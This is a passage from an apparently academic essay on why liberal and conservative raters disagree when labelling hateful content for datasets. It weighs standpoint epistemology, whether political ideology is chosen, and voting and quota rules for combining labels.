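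Someone would still have to judge the raters' reasons, and raters could learn to give acceptable ones. If a politically mixed panel judged the reasons by a rule the team published before seeing any labels, it would at least be harder for one designer to exclude inconvenient opinions.

A team can exclude a judgment from its definition of harm without silencing the person who made it. Rawls applies the same principles of toleration to reasonable and unreasonable doctrines. A team could refuse to let contempt for Black people lower a post's harm score and still think a platform should let people express that contempt.

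## Whether a political ideology can be a standpoint

Two raters can reasonably disagree without either knowing more than the other. But standpoint epistemologists, who study how people's place in society affects what they know, argue that on some questions, people with little power tend to understand things that people with more power miss. If liberal raters had this kind of advantage in judging attacks on minorities, a dataset team would have a reason to trust their labels over conservatives' labels.

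The theory starts from fairly ordinary assumptions. In an essay for The Philosopher, Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò cites Liam Kofi Bright's argument that these assumptions follow from basic empiricism (the view that knowledge comes from experience) and a plausible account of society. Most of the controversy is about who gets the advantage and what it covers.

### From a social position to a standpoint

Toole sets out three theses:

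- Situated knowledge: people's social positions affect what they experience, and therefore what they are likely to know.
- Epistemic privilege: marginalized people, who have less social power, have some advantages in knowledge, especially about how oppression works.
- Achievement: nobody has a standpoint automatically. People reach one through political or intellectual struggle, usually with others.

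Standpoint theory grew out of Marx's idea that workers are better placed than their employers to see exploitation. In 1983, Nancy Hartsock applied the idea to women, arguing that their lives offered a "privileged vantage point on male supremacy." Patricia Hill Collins argued in 1986 that Black women could recognize women's oppression more easily than white women, whose closeness to power could distort how they saw their own situation. In 2003, Alison Wylie distinguished the effects of a social position from a standpoint, which requires critical awareness of how power shapes people's understanding, including one's own.

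For Toole, someone has an epistemic advantage on a question if they are more likely to be right about it, because they have more relevant evidence or use it better. Such a person is not an epistemic peer of someone without the advantage.

Milanovich (2025), in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, uses one of Toole's examples to show how someone can have an advantage in knowledge without having a standpoint. Elsabeth, who uses a wheelchair, studies in a tall college building in Manhattan, where she waits for elevators and for people to open doors. In a survey on accessibility, she suggests specific improvements, while Janie, who isn't disabled, says things seem fine. Elsabeth's position has taught her more about the building, but Milanovich doesn't think this amounts to a standpoint. Elsabeth might develop one by working out with others why the college accepts such a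 building, why she has learned to feel ashamed of her body, and what her need for a safe bathroom has in common with that of transgender students.

The same distinction applies to raters. A Muslim rater who has had a phrase shouted at her from passing cars knows something about how people use it. To have a standpoint, she would also need to understand why others find the phrase harmless and how their reaction affects whose complaints a platform believes.

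### Does a standpoint need a social position?

There is a simple argument against treating liberalism or conservatism as a standpoint:

1. A standpoint needs a social position.
2. A political ideology is not a social position.
3. So a political ideology is not a standpoint.

Premise 2 is fairly secure. A social position consists largely of the situations a person regularly faces and how institutions and other people treat that person, whereas an ideology consists of beliefs and values. A landlord and the tenant he is evicting can both be conservatives. If the tenant became a liberal, that would not change her income or make it easier for her to find an apartment.

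But the argument shows only that an ideology isn't enough for a standpoint. The two could still be related, because the achievement thesis makes political consciousness part of a standpoint. Milanovich defines a standpoint as a political analysis of one or more social positions, and adds that a person's moral and political values affect which analysis she accepts. Two women with the same job and income could therefore develop different standpoints. Tilton and Toole explain in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference* that theorists prefer the term "feminist standpoint" to "women's standpoint" because people have to work to achieve a standpoint. Feminism is also a political outlook, so this standpoint is named after something very like an ideology.

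Unlike a political ideology, a standpoint covers a limited subject, such as how sexism works in an office, and has to fit the experiences of the people it concerns. A rater who ticks "extremely liberal" may be thinking of taxes or foreign policy, and needn't have examined anybody's experience. A question about ideology therefore can't identify the raters who have achieved a standpoint, even if more of those raters are liberals.

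### A majority vote or a critical analysis?

In *Duboisian leadership through standpoint epistemology*, Bright (2024) proposes a version of standpoint theory that, according to Milanovich, abandons the achievement thesis. In a passage Milanovich quotes, Bright worries that achieving a standpoint will come to mean agreeing with "what people with humanities Ph.Ds already think." He suggests that a group's standpoint is the view that would win a majority vote among the marginalized people whom the question affects, so researchers have to ask those people to find out what it is.

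Bright defends the majority's reliability with Condorcet's jury theorem. If each of 101 voters independently has a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. Individual marginalized people would therefore need only a modest advantage for their majority view to deserve a lot of trust.

Milanovich objects that marginalized people also live under what philosophers call bad ideology, meaning false beliefs that hide oppression and help it continue. They may have learned to be ashamed of themselves or absorbed propaganda about another marginalized group. If such beliefs reduced each voter's chance of being right to 40%, then by the same theorem the majority would be wrong about 98% of the time. And if all the voters followed one popular broadcaster, their votes wouldn't be independent, so adding more voters would help very little. Milanovich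 also objects that votes record what people believe but not how they came to believe it.

Suppose most members of an immigrant community shrug off a joke about deportation, but its activists call the joke hateful. Under Bright's proposal, the community's standpoint is that the joke is not hateful. Every member's view counts equally, whether liberal or conservative, and the views of liberals outside the community don't count. Under Milanovich's proposal, the activists may have the better claim to the standpoint if they can show that others shrug off such jokes because complaining has never helped. A conservative member of the community could have a standpoint too, but somebody would have to judge whether she had done the critical work.

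That judgment could be made dogmatically. In *Credibility and the Standpoint Expectation*, Flanigan (2022) imagines a woman who would like to stay home with her children and wishes politicians would make this affordable instead of subsidizing daycare. Flanigan argues that a listener can't tell whether her preference is a considered view or the product of a sexist upbringing. A liberal listener may be tempted to treat her conclusion as proof that she hasn't thought critically about her position. Flanigan also cites the Black writer John McWhorter, who expected some readers of his book *Woke Racism* to dismiss him as self-hating.

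Tilton and Toole accept that marginalized people can have a false picture of their own situation, but they warn against using this to dismiss people who challenge progressive views, because that would protect those views from criticism that may be correct. Milanovich similarly replies to Bright that a standpoint is always open to revision, and that an analysis fails as a standpoint if it doesn't fit the group's experience.

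This reply is only partly convincing, because Milanovich also writes that a community's own standards largely determine what counts as an achievement. A community of progressives could be willing to revise its analysis and still never consider a conservative's objection good. Bright's proposal avoids this problem, but under it a widespread mistake can count as a group's standpoint. His proposal is much easier for a dataset team to use, because the team could estimate the majority view by surveying a representative sample of the people a post targets, whatever their politics. There is no agreed test for whether a rater has achieved a standpoint.

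### Liberal raters outside the targeted group

Many liberal raters don't belong to the group that a post attacks. In both of Sap's studies, a white liberal judging an anti-Black post had no direct experience of being its target. Some theorists would conclude that such a rater can't have the relevant standpoint. Sharon Crasnow, for example, calls marginalization necessary but not sufficient for a standpoint, and Collins has written that the outlook Black women develop from their shared experiences is unavailable to others.

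Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, argues that if only marginalized people can achieve a standpoint, and everyone without one faces serious limits on what they can know, then privileged people can never properly understand other people's oppression. Tilton thinks this conclusion is false, and harmful because it gives privileged people an excuse for staying ignorant.

Tilton's main evidence is a comparison of two white feminists. In 1975, Susan Brownmiller argued that rape was a means of social control and not just random violence. But Angela Davis pointed out that Brownmiller's analysis also drew on the myth that Black men are especially likely to be rapists. Gerda Lerner had criticized that myth in 1972 and explained how it was used against Black women too. Tilton argues that Brownmiller's whiteness made her mistake more likely, but Lerner's work shows that it wasn't inevitable.

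The comparison also counts against treating an ideology as a standpoint. Brownmiller and Lerner were both feminists, so no one could have told from a broad political label which of them understood the myth.

According to Tilton, marginalized people start with three benefits. Their experience gives them evidence of how others keep them subordinate. It also conflicts with stereotypes about them, which gives them a reason to doubt them. And because the existing order disadvantages them, they have an incentive to understand it. Liberals outside a marginalized group have to start with other people's experiences instead, by reading, talking to members of the group and questioning their own assumptions. Tilton thinks standpoints come in degrees, so even a little of this work helps.

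People can easily overestimate how much they have learned. Tilton discusses what Mariana Ortega calls "loving, knowing ignorance," in which white feminists profess to love and know about women of color but understand them poorly. A liberal rater might show this ignorance by marking every use of a reclaimed slur as hateful, including friendly uses within the community.

Accepting the judgments of marginalized people doesn't produce a standpoint either. Tilton and Toole discuss a case in which a nonbinary person says that putting mermaids and aliens on the signs for gender-neutral bathrooms is harmful. Someone who accepts this without asking why may be right about the signs, but won't be able to explain the problem or notice a similar one elsewhere. Similarly, raters who have memorized a list of coded insults can label those phrases correctly, but may do no better than anyone else at recognizing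 a new one.

Liberal raters could therefore share a standpoint with the people a post targets, but only if they have worked to understand those people's situation, and conservatives can do that too. A conservative pastor who has spent ten years helping refugee families may understand anti-refugee abuse better than a liberal who has never met a refugee. More liberals than conservatives have plausibly made this effort, which would make ideology a rough guide to who has a standpoint, but none of the rating studies measured whether raters had made it.

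### Could conservatives have a standpoint?

Conservatives are sometimes the minority, as in Weerasooriya's pilot and on many American university faculties. But being in the minority in a rater pool is not much of a social position. People who label comments online usually work alone and never learn who else signed up, so they learn nothing from being outnumbered.

*Feminist Standpoint Theory vs. the Identitarian Ideology of the New Right* (Steizinger and Ashton, 2024) examines far-right writers, such as Guillaume Faye in France and Richard Spencer in the United States, who make the much more sweeping claim that multicultural societies suppress the identity of white Europeans. Like standpoint theorists, these writers tie knowledge to social groups and think some groups know better than others.

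Standpoint theorists attribute the supposed advantage to oppression, so if society oppressed different people, those people would have the advantage instead. The New Right claims that white Europeans are superior because of their biology or culture, and that oppression only stops them from showing it.

Steizinger and Ashton argue that the New Right's position is also inconsistent. Its writers say that standards of value belong to particular cultures. If European culture is superior only by its own standards, members of every other culture can say the same of theirs, and the New Right has to accept a kind of equality it rejects. If it is superior by universal standards, standards don't belong to particular cultures. Standpoint theorists face a similar problem if they say that all justification depends on social perspective but that marginalized perspectives are better in an absolute sense.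 Steizinger and Ashton advise them to claim an advantage only relative to certain standards, which people in other positions may share.

Their conclusion refers to "contemporary right-wing politics," but the argument covers only the New Right. Most conservative positions don't depend on the idea that cultures have fixed essences. Steizinger and Ashton's account allows a modest conservative claim, because they tie the advantage to social conditions and argue for it one subject at a time.

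The strongest version of the claim is about people who live as a political minority. For example, a conservative lecturer in a mostly liberal department might hear what her colleagues say about conservatives when they think none are present, because they assume she agrees with them. To get along, she has to learn how they see the world, without their having to do the same for her. Toole describes a similar double perspective among marginalized people, who have to anticipate how more powerful people will react. If the lecturer compared experiences with others and worked out how the department's habits make some insults seem normal, she would have done the kind of work the achievement thesis requires. She might then notice that a rating guide treats contempt for evangelical Christians as ordinary political criticism.

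One objection is that a minority in one department is not an oppressed group. American conservatives hold high political office and run large companies, and the lecturer may have plenty of power outside work. Milanovich's account of social positions partly answers this, because it includes people such as night-shift workers and bus riders, whose daily routines teach them things that others miss. Being a conservative in a liberal department could be a social position in this sense, even if it isn't oppression. But the epistemic privilege that standpoint theorists describe usually comes from being marginalized, so the lecturer would need to show that her colleagues' power over her career marginalizes her, not just that they disagree with her.

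Any advantage would also be narrow. It would come from being a dissenter, so a liberal in a conservative church could have one too. A conservative's advantage would cover contempt for conservatives in places like her department, but would give her no special insight into anti-Black posts. Some other claims to a conservative standpoint rest on religion or class. A poor rural conservative rater may know a lot about how people use "trailer trash," but a liberal neighbor would know it too.

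The little evidence available shows no sign of a conservative double perspective among raters. If conservatives had to learn how liberals think but not the reverse, Republicans should predict Democrats' reactions better than Democrats predict Republicans'. In the Weerasooriya study, the two parties predicted each other about equally well on general news comments. But the study didn't recruit people who live or work among political opponents, so it doesn't test the lecturer's claim directly.

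### Facts about slurs and judgments of hatefulness

Suppose raters must decide whether a post is hateful because it contains a phrase that some people use as a coded insult to Jews. Their answer depends on at least three things: how people use the phrase, how it affects Jewish readers, and whether these are bad enough to make the post hateful. Jewish raters may well have more evidence about the phrase's use and effects, but it is less clear that this gives them an advantage in judging how bad those must be for a post to count as hateful.

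Flanigan argues that experience teaches people what something is like, but not necessarily what to do about it. A retail worker knows what it is like to live on the minimum wage, but this doesn't make her an expert on whether raising it would cause unemployment. That is a factual question, so the limits of experience don't match the distinction between facts and values. Judges often keep victims of violence off juries in assault and murder trials because their experience might make them worse at weighing the evidence. A Jewish rater may know how a phrase hurts without knowing whether deleting it would reduce antisemitism.

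Toole gives an example that supports a broader advantage. Someone with a feminist standpoint may see sexual harassment where another sees harmless flirting, even if both know the term. "Harassment" is partly an evaluative word, so the first person seems to make a better moral judgment. But much of that advantage could come from noticing facts, for example that the man controls the woman's promotion and that the woman has already changed the subject twice. Once the first person points these out, the other may agree.

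Experience could also help people judge how serious a harm is. Someone who has never faced public humiliation because of their race may know that it hurts but badly underestimate how much. This is a reason to give targets' judgments extra weight in severity ratings, though it doesn't settle whether a platform should remove a post.

The role of values is especially clear in Milanovich's account, in which calling something a problem is partly telling others that "you should care about this too." People can have good reasons to say this, but saying it doesn't show that they are more likely to be right. A defender might reply that there are moral facts and that oppression helps people perceive them, but a religious conservative could equally say that years of prayer help believers perceive what is wrong with blasphemy. Without an independent way to check either perception, a dataset team has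 no neutral reason to trust one over the other.

Tilton and Toole recommend that outsiders give special weight to marginalized people's testimony on matters relevant to their experience, but still ask for the reasons behind it instead of accepting it automatically. A rater could learn from those reasons how antisemites use the coded phrase and how it affects Jewish readers, and then decide whether the post is hateful.

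### What would show an advantage?

A gap between liberal and conservative ratings can't show that either group knows better. Flanigan knows of no general evidence that oppression makes people better at acquiring knowledge. Toole cites research suggesting that marginality helps with some kinds of problem-solving, but judging slurs is a very different task. Tilton treats where marginalization helps as an empirical question.

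A better test would ask raters to predict something that researchers can measure separately, such as how many members of the targeted group leave a forum after seeing a post. Both sides could accept accurate prediction as a standard, so this would also suit the limited, relative kind of advantage that Steizinger and Ashton defend. In this invented example, two raters predict how many Black readers will leave after seeing each of three posts:

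| Post | Readers who leave | Liberal's prediction | Conservative's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 45% | 45% |
| B | 40% | 65% | 40% |
| C | 60% | 85% | 45% |

The liberal's predictions are always off by 25 points, while the conservative's are off by only about 13 on average. But the liberal ranks the posts correctly, and a team could correct the predictions by subtracting 25. The conservative can't tell the worst post from the mildest. Researchers would therefore need to report both how well raters rank posts and how far off their predictions are. Neither result depends on who gives the higher harm ratings.

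To find the source of an advantage, researchers could compare raters who differ in only one respect:

- If social position helps, members of the targeted group should predict better than outsiders with the same politics.
- If ideology helps, liberals should predict better than conservatives both inside and outside the group.
- If critical work helps, people who have done it should predict better than others with the same position and politics.

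Toole compares consciousness-raising, in which people meet to examine patterns in their experiences, to the training of an expert. Researchers could test that comparison by randomly assigning some raters to study and discuss accounts by members of the targeted group. If those raters better predicted reactions to posts containing new insults, memorizing phrases couldn't explain the improvement. Raters should also predict reactions to posts unrelated to the group, since someone who does better on every subject may simply be good at predicting people.

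Choosing a measure of harm would be difficult. If activists' opinions were the standard, raters who share their politics would score well almost by definition. Targets' own reports are better, but targets who have learned to feel ashamed may play down the harm. Leaving a forum is easier to observe, but people also leave out of boredom, so researchers would need to compare the departure rate with that of readers who saw a neutral post.

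The Weerasooriya study comes closest to this test, but its raters predicted whether a political group would find a comment offensive, not how a post would affect the people it attacked. It therefore gives no evidence that liberals are better at judging attacks on minorities. Researchers could test the lecturer's claim in the same way, by asking liberal and conservative faculty which classroom remarks make conservative students stop speaking. If the conservatives predicted this better but had no advantage with anti-Black posts, that would be good evidence that they have a real advantage, but only in judging effects on other conservatives.

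## Whether ideology is chosen, and whether that matters

A simpler argument for treating a rater's politics differently from race or gender is that people choose their politics, but nobody chooses to be Black or a woman. Someone who accepts this might give Black raters extra weight on anti-Black posts but never give liberals or conservatives extra weight, because anyone could have picked the other side. "Chosen" can mean at least four things here:

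- Picked at will: a person could adopt it or drop it just by deciding to.
- Open to reasons: a person would change it in response to good enough evidence or arguments.
- Something a person is responsible for: others can fairly praise or blame the person for it, or expect the person to bear its costs.
- Not fixed by social position: people of the same race, class or gender can differ in it.

A belief can be chosen in one sense and not in another. A nurse who stops trusting an old drug after reading a convincing trial is responding to reasons, but she couldn't have simply decided to keep trusting it. A man raised in a sect that punished questions may be unmoved by every argument against it, and few people would blame him. But his sister, with the same upbringing, may have left at 18, so their social position didn't determine what they believe.

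### Believing at will

Doxastic voluntarism is the view that people can believe things at will. The philosopher William Alston made the best-known case against it in a 1988 paper. He asks readers to try to believe, right now, that the United States is still a British colony, and to imagine a $500 million reward for succeeding. Most people can say the words or act as if they were true, but can't make themselves believe them, even for the money.

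Alston thinks people almost never control their beliefs directly, as they do when raising an arm, or by doing a few simple things, as they do when opening a door. Over months or years, someone can try to acquire a particular belief by choosing what to read and whom to talk to, but this often fails. People can still influence how they form beliefs. They can look for more evidence or listen to critics, without knowing in advance what they will end up thinking.

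The colony example is easy because the evidence is overwhelming. The evidence on whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment is mixed, so perhaps people can choose what to believe about that. Alston considers a similar case, a general who has to commit troops without knowing where the enemy is. In his view, the general adopts an assumption to act on, which is not the same as believing it. Similarly, a voter who can't tell which party has the better economic plan can decide to vote for one without believing its plan is better.

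Ideology also involves loyalty and a label, and people have more control over these than over their beliefs. Anyone can select "conservative" on their next questionnaire. Yeung and Quek found that the standard survey question partly measures attachment to a political side, so it could record a switch by someone whose beliefs had hardly changed.

Robert Adams argued in 1985 that people can be to blame for states of mind they never chose, such as ingratitude or contempt. A rater who despises immigrants can't stop by deciding to, but on Adams's view his neighbors can still blame him for it and ask him to justify it.

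### Genes, parents and partners

Twin studies estimate how much of the variation in ideology comes from genes. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar environments, any extra similarity between identical twins should be genetic:

genetic share = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

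Peter Hatemi and colleagues published the largest analysis of this kind in 2014, using over 12,000 pairs of twins from five democracies. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* (Schwabe, Jonker and van den Berg, 2015) reports that its combined estimates attributed 40% of the variation in ideology to genes, 18% to the environment that twins share and 42% to experiences that differ between them. Correlations of 0.58 for identical twins and 0.38 for fraternal twins would give these figures. The genetic share would be twice the difference between the two correlations, or 0.40. The shared environment would account for the other 0.18 of the identical twins' similarity, and individual experience and measurement error would account for the remaining 0.42 of the variation.

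The 40% figure describes differences between people, not how much of any one person's opinions comes from genes. Hatemi's team also searched the genome for specific variants linked to ideology and found no statistically significant links.

The main objection is to the equal environments assumption. Parents and friends may treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, which could make identical twins' politics more similar for non-genetic reasons. If this added just 0.10 to the identical twins' correlation in the example, the true genetic share would be 20%, half the original estimate. *Twin Studies of Political Behavior*, a critique of earlier research by Alford, Funk and Hibbing, argues that tests of the assumption have been weak and that much of their evidence suggests it is false.

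In *Do heritability estimates of political phenotypes suffer from an equal environment assumption violation*, Littvay tested the equal environment assumption by checking whether Minnesota twins had shared a bedroom, friends or classes, or had dressed alike. Violations appeared in 5% of the statistical models, about the share expected by chance at the threshold used, and they pushed the estimates in no consistent direction. This is reassuring about the experiences measured, but identical twins might also stay in closer touch as adults, which the measures don't cover.

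Studies of twins raised in different homes partly avoid the problem. Schwabe and colleagues cite a Minnesota study that put the genetic share of conservatism at 56%, although separated twins can still end up in similar families. In the other direction, the formula underestimates the role of genes because people tend to marry someone with similar politics, which makes fraternal twins more alike genetically than it assumes. The genetic share is probably well above zero, but the 40% figure is imprecise.

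Adoption studies can also separate genes from upbringing, because adoptive parents raise their children without passing on their genes. *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes* compared 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30. Both genes and upbringing contributed to most of the seven attitudes studied. Upbringing mattered most for political orientation and egalitarianism, while genetic effects were largest for religiousness and social liberalism.

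However, parents don't simply hand down their politics. More than half of Americans either misperceive their parents' party or reject it, according to the American Sociological Association's *More Than Half of ‘Children’ Misperceive or Reject Parents’ Political Party Affiliations* (2015). Parents could still have a good deal of influence. If children picked at random among Democrat, Republican and independent, a third would match a given parent, so even a match rate of 45% would be well above chance.

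Genes seem to influence political ideology more once people leave home. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) cites research in which genes explained almost none of the variation in liberalism and conservatism among adolescents, but a substantial share after age 21. One explanation is that young adults choose friends and news sources that suit their inclinations. If so, genes shape ideology partly through people's own choices, and asking whether an ideology is inherited or chosen is misleading. But the paper's own study of 1,440 German families found no significant rise in the genetic share of variation in authoritarianism and attitudes to group hierarchy between the ages of about 15 and 27.

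### Changing sides as an adult

Research summarized by Ksiazkiewicz, Klemmensen and colleagues in *Sources of Stability in Social and Economic Ideological Orientations* finds that ideology is stable after young adulthood. But it can still change. *There Are Two Americas, and Age Is the Divider*, which uses US surveys from 1974 to 2018, finds that people become more conservative by about age 45.

Rasmussen, Weinschenk and colleagues followed 2,471 Danish twins over ten years in *Genetic and environmental influences on the stability of political attitudes*. According to Dolan (2024), in *Twin study sheds light on what influences shifts in political ideology*, genes influenced the twins' initial ideology but not how it changed. Changes in social ideology came from surroundings the twins shared. Changes in economic ideology came from both shared surroundings and experiences that only one twin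 had, which could include losing a job.

Partners also seem to influence each other's politics. In *A House Divided*, Yang, Olaru and colleagues (2025) tracked 3,980 politically mixed couples in the Netherlands, Switzerland and Germany for 14 to 24 years. The more left-wing partner generally moved right and the more right-wing partner moved left. Some of this could be a statistical artifact, since couples who look unusually far apart in one survey will tend to look closer in the next. Still, people choose their partners, and living together for twenty years probably has some effect on their politics.

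None of these studies shows whether people changed their minds for good reasons. A husband may move left because his wife has better arguments, or because he wants to stop arguing with her. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) contrasts models in which people settle their opinions early with models in which they update them as they learn more. Repeated interviews can help distinguish the two, because a person who has updated should give the new answer again two years later, while a person with a settled outlook should drift back to the old one. But a lasting change could still come from social pressure.

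Likewise, a genetic influence on ideology doesn't prevent people from revising it in response to reasons. Talent for mathematics probably runs in families, but mathematicians still abandon a proof when someone finds a mistake in it.

### The argument from choice

The argument for treating ideology differently from race or gender can now be set out:

1. People choose their ideology, but not their race or gender.
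2. If people choose a trait, it can't give their judgments a claim to extra weight.
3. So a rater's ideology gives no claim to extra weight, even if race or gender does.

If "choose" means picking at will, premise 1 is false, or at least false of the beliefs that make up most of an ideology. If it means that ideology isn't fixed by social position, the premise is true, but then talk of choice adds nothing to the point that an ideology isn't a social position. People bear some responsibility for their politics, though probably less if they heard only one side while growing up. Many people's politics are also open to reasons to some degree, whereas race isn't a view and so can't be open or closed to reasons.

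Religion is the hard case for premise 2. People convert or lose their faith, but most treat religion as an identity, and *Not So Irrelevant* (Brinkerhoff, 2025) lists it alongside gender and race. Suppose a woman chose to convert to Islam last year and now wears a headscarf. If strangers have shouted at her on the bus since then, she has learned something about anti-Muslim abuse. A man from a Muslim family whom nobody takes for a Muslim may have learned much less about it, although he never chose his background. Under premise 2, the convert would get no extra weight because she chose her religion, which seems backwards.

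Responsibility doesn't support premise 2 either. A man who uses a wheelchair because he crashed while driving drunk is to blame for the crash, but he knows as much about broken elevators as any other wheelchair user. People also learn nothing relevant from some unchosen traits. An heir didn't choose to be born rich, but being born rich doesn't make him a good judge of jokes about eviction.

Leaving a religion can mean losing family and community, so a defender could reply that religion isn't a real choice. That risk is a good reason to protect believers from discrimination, but it doesn't show which insults hurt them. Some people would also face similar losses if they changed their politics. A preacher's daughter who becomes a liberal, or an activist who becomes a conservative, could lose most of their friends.

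### Protected belief in British law

British equality law protects religion and philosophical belief as well as race and sex, so judges there have had to decide which beliefs qualify. The leading case is Grainger v Nicholson, from 2009. Tim Nicholson, head of sustainability at a property company, said that he had lost his job because of his belief that people must cut carbon emissions to avoid catastrophic climate change. The appeal tribunal held that such a belief could qualify, and set out five conditions:

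- The person must genuinely hold the belief.
- It must be a belief, and not just an opinion based on the information currently available.
- It must concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behavior.
- It must be reasonably cogent, serious, cohesive and important.
- It must be worthy of respect in a democratic society, compatible with human dignity and not in conflict with other people's fundamental rights.

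None of these conditions depends on whether the person chose the belief. They also give little weight to whether the person is open to reasons, and the condition about current information may even count against a view that its holder would drop after the next news report. The judge suggested that supporting a political party might not qualify, but that belief in a political philosophy such as socialism or free-market capitalism could. This resembles the distinction between partisanship and ideology, so a rater's considered libertarianism might be protected even if loyalty to the Republican Party is not.

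Forstater v CGD Europe concerned which beliefs are worthy of respect. Maya Forstater lost her position at a think tank after posting her view that sex is biological and cannot change. A tribunal ruled in 2019 that this belief was not worthy of respect. The appeal tribunal reversed the ruling in 2021, saying that only beliefs akin to Nazism or totalitarianism would fail that condition. This standard is far more lenient than Rawls's test of who is reasonable.

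The appeal tribunal also said that it was not taking a side in the debate about transgender rights. The law can stop an employer from punishing someone for a belief without implying that the belief is true or that its holder has any special insight. A dataset company could therefore be required to treat a conservative rater equally at work without having to give that rater's labels extra weight. The argument from choice does not clearly separate fairness to the rater from trust in the rater's judgment.

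### When a belief's causes have nothing to do with its truth

The argument from choice counts against ideology because people supposedly control it, but another worry is that they have too little control over it. If a rater would have had the opposite politics with different genes, parents or partners, she may wonder why she should trust her own views at all.

Philosophers call such causes irrelevant influences. Brinkerhoff defines one as a factor that affects what a person believes but has no bearing on whether the belief is true, or on how well placed the person is to judge it. She takes the second part of this definition from Roger White, who distinguishes the reasons that justify a belief from its wider causes. Growing up in a conservative town could be an irrelevant influence on someone's view of gun control, since the town's politics don't make the view true or false.

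But an accidental cause isn't enough to discredit a belief. Most people learned the multiplication table only because someone made them, and it is still correct. Katia Vavova proposes that people should lower their confidence only to the extent that they have good reason, independent of the beliefs in question, to think they are mistaken. A liberal can't dismiss the worry about her upbringing by saying her parents were right if her only evidence for that is the politics they taught her.

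Vavova's principle is hard to apply to a whole ideology. If a liberal sets aside all her political views, she may have too little left to judge whether her upbringing misled her. A single narrow belief, such as one about how often people use a phrase as an insult, is easier to assess because she can check how people use it.

Brinkerhoff argues that social identity can be evidence of error and of accuracy at the same time. It can give people a stake in an answer, which may distort how they handle evidence. It can also help them notice what others miss, as standpoint theorists argue. Both kinds of evidence are higher-order, meaning they concern how well someone has judged a question rather than the question itself.

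To decide which is stronger, Brinkerhoff asks whether the person would still want the outcome if the belief were false. In one example, Fatima, a philosophy professor, rates her department's friendliness to women at 4 out of 10, knowing that a low score will lead to improvements. If the department were already friendly, she would have no reason to want those changes, so her wish for them probably didn't produce the low rating. In another, Veronica, a very rich investor, believes that a tax cut for people like her would benefit everyone. She would have reason to want the cut even if it didn't, because she would gain millions. She knows from experience how investment can save companies, but poorer people know from experience how tax-funded programs help them. Brinkerhoff concludes that Fatima can keep her belief, while Veronica should probably revise hers.

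The test works less well when a person's motives are mixed. Fatima, for example, might welcome a new hiring budget for women even in a friendly department. How much weight each kind of evidence gets is also a matter of judgment, and Brinkerhoff doesn't claim otherwise. In a case about an African American student who supports reparations for slavery, she thinks the two kinds of evidence might cancel out. The student could then keep his belief, though he would do well to look into it further.

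A small change in the question can also change whether a trait gives someone good evidence about the answer. Brinkerhoff thinks being a woman gives someone good evidence about the moral considerations involved in abortion, but not about whether the US Constitution protects abortion.

### Experience matters more than choice

Brinkerhoff doesn't discuss political ideology, but her approach helps explain why it usually deserves less weight than race. Ideology gives raters a stake in many labels. A Democrat may want a false story about a Republican senator to stay up whether or not it does harm, which is what the test warns about. Identifying as a Democrat provides little experience to offset that stake. Being Black can also give a rater a stake in how people judge a racist post, but it often brings years of direct experience with the kind of treatment the post encourages.

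The original contrast between Black and conservative raters seemed to depend on choice because it compared a trait, being Black, with what is largely a set of views. It would be fairer to compare a Black rater's view that a post is racist with a conservative rater's view that it isn't. Reasons could change either view, and neither rater chose theirs at will. The Black rater's view may still deserve more trust, but only because of what that rater has seen and heard.

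Raters' judgments are open to reasons, which supports asking raters to explain their labels. But this is true whatever a rater's race or politics, so it can't justify giving ideology less weight.

A chosen ideology can also be relevant because of the experience linked to it. Someone who freely joined a white nationalist forum and later left may recognize its coded insults faster than almost any other rater.

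## Combining labels when raters divide by ideology

Even a team that knows why its raters disagree has to decide how to combine their labels. The three readings of the political gap recommend different things:

- If the gap is partisan bias, the team should find the raters who apply a double standard and correct or drop their labels.
- If it is reasonable disagreement, the team should represent both sides under a procedure that each could accept as fair.
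- If some raters have a standpoint, the team should give their labels more weight on the subjects it covers.

Suppose a comment mocking Muslims offends 70% of Democratic raters, 30% of Republicans and 50% of independents. Counting the three groups equally gives 50%. If the team hides the fact that a Republican politician wrote the comment, suppose the Democrats' figure drops to 50% and the others stay the same. Using the new figure would give 43%. If the team instead kept the original ratings but gave half the total weight to a panel of Muslim raters, 80% of whom took offense, the result would be 65%. With a cutoff of 50%, the comment could be labeled offensive or not, depending on what the team thinks explains the gap between Democrats and Republicans.

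A team that drops raters for disagreeing with the majority, without evidence that they apply a double standard, will lose honest dissenters too. Giving raters extra weight for their standpoint is harder, because there is no agreed test for who has one. A team would probably use group membership instead, which only roughly indicates what raters know.

### Majority vote and party quotas

Under a majority vote, the label depends on who signed up. If the pool is 66% Democratic, 23% Republican and 11% independent, like the one in Weerasooriya's pilot, the expected share of "offensive" votes on the comment is:

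0.66 × 70% + 0.23 × 30% + 0.11 × 50% = 58.6%

A rater drawn at random from the lopsided pool has about a 59% chance of labeling the comment offensive, compared with 50% in a pool split into equal thirds. A majority vote magnifies this difference. Five random raters from the lopsided pool will label the comment offensive about 66% of the time, and 101 raters will do so about 96% of the time. Hiring more raters from the same pool makes the label more consistent but doesn't reduce its dependence on the pool's politics.

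Party quotas set the pool's composition in advance. A team that already has labels from a lopsided pool can instead calculate the percentage within each party and average the three results. This also gives 50%, but less precisely, because a third of the result depends on the few independents. For this comment, 100 raters from the lopsided pool would give about as precise an estimate as 57 from an evenly divided one.

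Political quotas are hard to fill. Ali and colleagues tried to recruit a politically balanced sample but still ended up with too few conservatives. Raters who know that a study needs Republicans can also lie about their party to get the work.

Balancing a panel involves a value judgment about how much weight each group should get. A team can give Democrats, Republicans and independents a third of the votes each, weight the groups by their share of the population so that each person counts equally, or leave out independents and split the votes evenly between the two parties. These rules can produce different labels. If only 40% of independents had taken offense, equal thirds would give 47%, just under the cutoff, while a panel of only Democrats and Republicans would still give 50%.

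A panel balanced by party may contain no Muslims, even when the comment being rated is about Muslims. Balancing by religion as well would help, but each added trait makes the quotas harder to fill, and someone has to decide which traits matter. Equal representation is easiest to defend for deciding whether to remove a comment, which depends heavily on values. For a factual question, such as whether a politician signed a particular order, giving both parties equal votes doesn't make the answer more accurate.

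### Requiring agreement across viewpoints

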